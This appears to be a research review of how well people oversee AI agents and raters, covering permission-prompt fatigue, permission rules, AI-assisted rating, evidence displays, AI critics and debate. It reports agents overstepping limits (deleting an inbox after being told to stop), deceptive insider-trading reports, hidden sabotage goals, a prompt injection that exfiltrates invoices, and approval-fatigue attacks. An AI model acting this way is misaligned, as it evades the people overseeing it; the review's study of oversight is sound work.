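| Reading time | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The first reviewer is ten times as likely as the second to stop the harmful action, but their approval rates differ by only about two percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the first reviewer's mistaken refusals, and it would be less than half a point if neither reviewer made any. The first reviewer's approval rate is also close to the 97% that looked alarming among Claude Code's users.

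### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment to find out how often people miss a harmful action. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check that Anthropic had developed to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

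Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, so the first reviewer in the example probably couldn't keep up her 80% for 50 minutes. But testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster from the start.

Testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. But the planted command was obviously dangerous, while real ones may look routine. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check in this experiment. It published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

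Approval fatigue could also help an attacker. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause it. An agent trying to sabotage a project could do the same by asking for many harmless permissions before the harmful one.

More attention would not always be enough, because some prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had given too little information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

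### Replacing prompts with rules or interruptions

People who tire of approval prompts often give the agent standing permission instead. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Rules are a finer form of control in principle, because people can decide in advance what matters to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending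 or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. About 60% of these actions went ahead, compared with about 40% in the group asked to approve every step. The rules themselves let few of these actions through. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

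Approval fatigue can't easily explain this result, because the people with fewer prompts checked them less successfully. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. The groups' tools also differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the cause.

Other users let the agent work and interrupt it when something seems wrong. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. So experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often.

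This could be a better use of attention, if people interrupt when they see signs of trouble. The figures can't show whether they do, because an interruption may correct an error, add a new request or reflect a change of mind, and nobody knows how many errors passed without one. Interrupting also works only if the person is watching and the agent obeys in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

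### How many errors people catch when they oversee agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI gives users nearly every form of control, including editing the plan, taking over the browser, approving important actions and reviewing the final answer.

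Twelve employees of a technology company did three tasks with an AI agent that they could correct at every stage, and 16 of their 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made up an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

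The researchers then looked for a better way to display what the agent had done. In their final experiment, another 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, but could not edit anything. Half of the answers were correct. Each person used both the standard record of the agent's actions and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Standard record | New display |
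|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the middle rows were calculated from the published averages. By these counts, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them, since a mark appeared whenever the agent reported success in its own record. In an earlier test of three other displays, participants who approved wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

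Programmers with full editing control did no better in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues. The 36 participants asked a coding agent to write short functions. They could edit and test the code and discuss it with the agent. Some functions had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

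Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the other tasks. They were not typing for 62% of that time, compared with 43% on the other tasks, and may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Software that measured engagement by keystrokes would not have counted this time. Participants presumably spent some of the extra minutes repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower checking finds more errors.

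Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. Their confidence hardly changed, so the feedback may have made them check more carefully without making them doubt their own judgement. Practice could also explain the improvement.

Better information can help even when people can only approve or refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so the approval prompt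 contains no reason to refuse.

Four groups of 20 had the same two buttons but saw different amounts of information.

| Information in the prompt | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 68% | 13% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 76% | 14% |

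People with more information refused more actions, both harmful and harmless, which suggests a lower threshold for refusing. But they also became better at telling the two apart, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. Nobody had editing control, so it played no part in these results. The last change, from the log to the summary, could be due to chance.

In the invoice example, reviewers could read in the summary that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices, so they no longer had to work this out from the log. The summary seemed to help less when the harm depended on a longer chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the summary. They suggest that a single sentence may not convey how data passed through several files before it was sent out.

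## Raters checking AI answers through editable subtasks

AI developers pay people, usually called raters, to judge what their models produce. A rater may decide whether an answer is true, which of two replies is better, or whether an agent behaved suspiciously. Developers use these judgements to train and test their models, so training can reward an AI's mistakes if raters repeat them. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of using AI to help raters, one of which let them edit the steps leading to an answer.

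The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements about 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions, such as those about customs in different countries, and some were puzzles. For others, raters judged which of two replies a user had preferred, or when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. In the items closest to oversight, they judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously during a long task.

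### Three versions of the same task

Three raters judged each item in each version of the task, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. In the version without help, raters saw only the question and its context.

In another version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers, with a short reason for each. The researchers showed the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer.

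In the version with subtasks, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it filled in that subtask's box with an answer the rater could edit. Otherwise, it left the box empty for the rater. The AI then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

For the water report, one subtask might be to find the household consumption figure in the source table. If the AI misread the table the same way every time, the box would already contain the wrong figure, 4.8. The employee could change it to the correct 4.3, but she would first have to suspect an error.

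### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Help seemed to make little difference to overall accuracy. Groups were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidates and 64.5% with subtasks. The researchers then sorted the items by whether the AI model behind each kind of help had answered correctly on its own.

| Group answers that were correct | AI wrong | AI right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
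| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 20.6% | 83.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89.1% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, groups gave far fewer correct answers where the AI was wrong. Where the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidates and 11.5 points with subtasks. These changes nearly cancel out in the average. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so average accuracy works out to about 62.5% without help (0.653 × 76.3 + 0.347 × 36.7) and about 61.7% with candidates (0.653 × 83.6 + 0.347 × 20.6).

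In 1,000 such items, Sonnet would make 347 mistakes. Groups without help would answer 127 of those items correctly, and groups with candidates only 71. On the other 653 items, groups without help would answer 498 correctly, and groups with candidates 546. The 56 lost corrections matter more than the 48 extra correct answers, because a developer who already has Sonnet's answers gains little from raters who agree with the correct ones.

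Average accuracy could also improve while people continue to miss the AI's errors. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, candidates would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 69% of items. For subtasks, the threshold is about 56%, which Gemini's accuracy already exceeded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with an AI assistant that was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Some followed its wrong recommendations, but the gains from its correct ones were larger.

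Subtasks seem mainly to have made raters less willing to depart from the AI's answer, while candidates also made them worse at telling when they should. This interpretation comes from a signal detection calculation that counts a correct answer as a catch when the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer as a false alarm when the AI was right. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.38 to 0.16 with candidates but barely changed with subtasks, from 0.41 to 0.45. The calculation is rough because on many items a rater could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

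Independent human judgement was valuable because people and AI made different mistakes. On the test items, someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided group or the AI would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with only 75% for someone choosing perfectly between the two AI models. In practice, nobody can choose perfectly. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources, and even with the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

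### Boxes the AI had already filled in

Raters given subtasks often had little to fill in. On the questions about customs, the AI completed 96% of the boxes and left none empty in 86.5% of sessions. Raters could have used their editing control to question every answer, but nothing required them to form their own.

The rule for filling in boxes treats agreement among the AI's own answers as confidence, but an AI can make the same mistake every time. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that unaided groups got right. An interface that asks people only about the AI's uncertain answers would direct their attention away from errors like these.

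One item shows how pre-filled subtasks can steer a rater. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters had to say which of two replies the user had preferred. Without help, all three raters chose the right one. Gemini's subtasks covered which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and the pre-filled answers favoured the wrong reply. All three raters with subtasks chose that reply, even though they spent 57 to 347 seconds on the item, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for those without help. The correct answer was only one user's preference, and raters did not see the earlier conversation, so the example is better evidence that subtasks influenced raters than that they caused errors.

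In another case, the subtasks led raters to wrong answers even though Gemini's own final answer was correct. The question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Raters saw only the subtasks, and each rater started from a different pre-filled name and ended with a different wrong director.

Candidates had a similar effect even though raters had to choose among them. On deception items where the AI's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded about half the time, since the question had two possible answers. The raters didn't know which candidate the AI preferred, so its more persuasive reasons may have misled them.

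An earlier experiment gave people more of the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested subtasks on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. On average, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks and passed 20% of them to people. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that needed web searches and by 25 points on questions about long texts. But people received only 0.5% of the subtasks for the long texts, so most of that 25-point gain probably came from the AI's own answers.

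Subtasks did not improve results on any of the three sets of deception questions. The AI had split the conversations by topic. When an assistant gave gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were about gardening, and none covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the AI state the overall question and explain how each subtask related to it.

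### Unsafe plans, deception and sabotage

The results for the items closest to oversight were mixed.

| | No help | Candidates | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed unsafe plans recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| Deception items judged correctly | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Sabotage items judged correctly | About 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Every household plan in that row was unsafe, so the result is the share of unsafe plans each group caught. Groups without help missed about 10% of these plans, compared with 19% for groups with candidates and 15% for groups with subtasks. Groups with either kind of help were also better at recognising safe plans, so they may have become more willing to approve plans in general.

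Unaided people were particularly useful on the unsafe tasks. Among those that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People were also more cautious about safe tasks, refusing 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted. If an AI's help makes people less cautious, they could stop catching the unsafe tasks that Sonnet misses.

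The deception items were so hard that neither the groups nor the AI models did better than chance. In one, an assistant gave medical information that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's preferred candidate said the assistant had been truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates agreed.

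In one set of items, an AI agent traded shares after receiving insider tips and then reported to its manager. People corrected Sonnet on 31 honest reports that it had wrongly labeled deceptive, but they caught no deceptive reports that it had missed. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people had missed.

The sabotage items were long records of agents doing routine work, such as handling email or invoices. Some of the agents had also pursued a hidden harmful goal. Unlike the programmers who received insecure code suggestions, these raters knew they were looking for suspicious behaviour. Groups with either kind of help did better than those without, perhaps because the AI could follow routine operations that were tedious for a person to check. Xu and colleagues had found a similar division of strengths, with people noticing signs of everyday fraud and AI detecting sabotage within routine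 operations.

With subtasks, the groups reached 71.7% accuracy, the same as Gemini alone. But there were only 106 sabotage items, and the plausible ranges for the three versions overlap widely. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. In one record, raters who agreed with the AI that the agent was suspicious were marked wrong, although the agent had tried to send out private data. The key seems to be based on whether the sabotage succeeded.

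### Other explanations for the differences

Shi and colleagues recruited people for the three versions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. The comparisons are therefore observational, so the people using one version may have been more careful than those using another. This is a serious concern for the household plans, because only 11 people made all the judgements without help, while 21 worked with candidates and 43 with subtasks.

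The researchers used a different AI model for each kind of help. They let the models search the web when answering factual questions alone, but not when helping raters. Raters sometimes received worse advice than the AI answers used for comparison. Accuracy with candidates fell by 26.3 points on the questions that needed web searches.

On the questions about customs, a difference in input format made subtasks look much more helpful than they were until the researchers corrected it. Raters had to mark four statements as true or false. The researchers' software initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided judgements because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none from the version with subtasks, whose interface controlled the format.

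The study did not include accept/reject review. Raters with subtasks received new questions, suggested answers and editing control together, while unaided raters received none of these. The drop in corrections therefore doesn't show that editing control made people worse at catching errors. An experiment could test this by giving all raters the same subtasks and suggested answers, but letting some edit each answer and others only accept or reject it. A third group could answer each subtask before seeing the AI's suggestion, as in one of the cognitive forcing designs.

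### Evidence without a verdict

Help can also mean giving raters information and letting them draw the conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Raters could research a sentence themselves, and most groups also had help from an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

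The researchers divided participants into ten groups, nine of which saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and did worse than unaided people.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

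Showing raters search results and quotations helped them where the AI was right and did not make them worse where it was wrong. d′, calculated the same way as before, rises from about 0.85 to 1.18, which suggests raters became better at judging the sentences. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was correct, but misled raters when it was wrong.

The quotations may have been sound even where the verdict was wrong, since an AI can draw a bad conclusion from good evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences only by the final verdict, so they could not measure the effect of misleading quotations. An AI trying to hide an error could choose quotations that support the error.

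The benefit also faded as raters gained experience. Unaided accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% by a later round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the harder sentences, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests an interface only on new raters could therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they are experienced.

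Evidence also helps only if people look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Their own experiment put two documents inside the interface, where participants could open them with a click. The 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, a task close to accept/reject review.

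Participants called the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents, so those most likely to accept a wrong verdict may be the least likely to check the evidence.

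*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a fact-checking process that displays smaller factual claims, the AI's answer to each and the documents behind them. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the result, such displays can reduce blind trust but may also lead people to reject good advice.

### Comments that raters could keep or delete

Another approach is to have an AI list possible faults in the work. In an early example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For the test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and checked that a critic missed each one at least some of the time. The AI critics still caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes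 on each piece of code.

Some contractors started with the AI's comments already in their review. They could keep, delete or reword each comment and add their own. They mostly kept or deleted comments and less often reworded or added any, and many essentially used the editor to accept or reject what the AI had written.

Contractors who had the AI's comments wrote more thorough reviews of naturally occurring bugs than those who didn't. They also reported fewer invented or trivial problems than the AI did alone, though more than people working without it. Their reviews were no more thorough than the AI's, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

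Pre-filled text affected the two tasks differently because leaving it unchanged meant accepting the AI's answer for raters but objecting to the code for contractors. Automation bias would therefore make raters miss errors and contractors raise false alarms. A tool for finding rare but dangerous flaws might start with a list of suspected problems and ask people to dismiss the ones that aren't real. This still wouldn't help with flaws the critic failed to list, and contractors rarely added comments.

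Reviewers also need time to dismiss false alarms, and the AI critics produced many. McAleese and colleagues found that critics were more likely to catch a bug when they made more claims, but also more likely to invent one. The code samples were short, so the results may not apply to changes spread across a large program.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person chooses between them. Researchers proposed this as a way to supervise AI because a false claim should be harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. The debaters help the judge find errors, but the judge still has to recognise which side has exposed a real one.

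One of Jain and colleagues' ten groups saw a simple debate, in which one AI text argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. These raters did about as well as those without help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. The debate avoided the harm of a single wrong verdict but lost the benefit of a correct one. It contained twice as much text as any other form of help, so some raters may have ignored it.

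Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side of an AI debate uses persuasive tricks. They created 68 debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they had one side use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose who was guilty.

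The tricks shifted judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. They worked for both true and false accusations. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks mattered. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average persuasive argument might have less effect.

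Only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used a trick. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them, but people who already doubted an argument may also have been more likely to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

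Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges whose explanations didn't mention it. The first group may have read more carefully, or the physical evidence may have been clearer in some stories. A direct test would be to ask a random half of the judges to list the physical evidence against each suspect before choosing.
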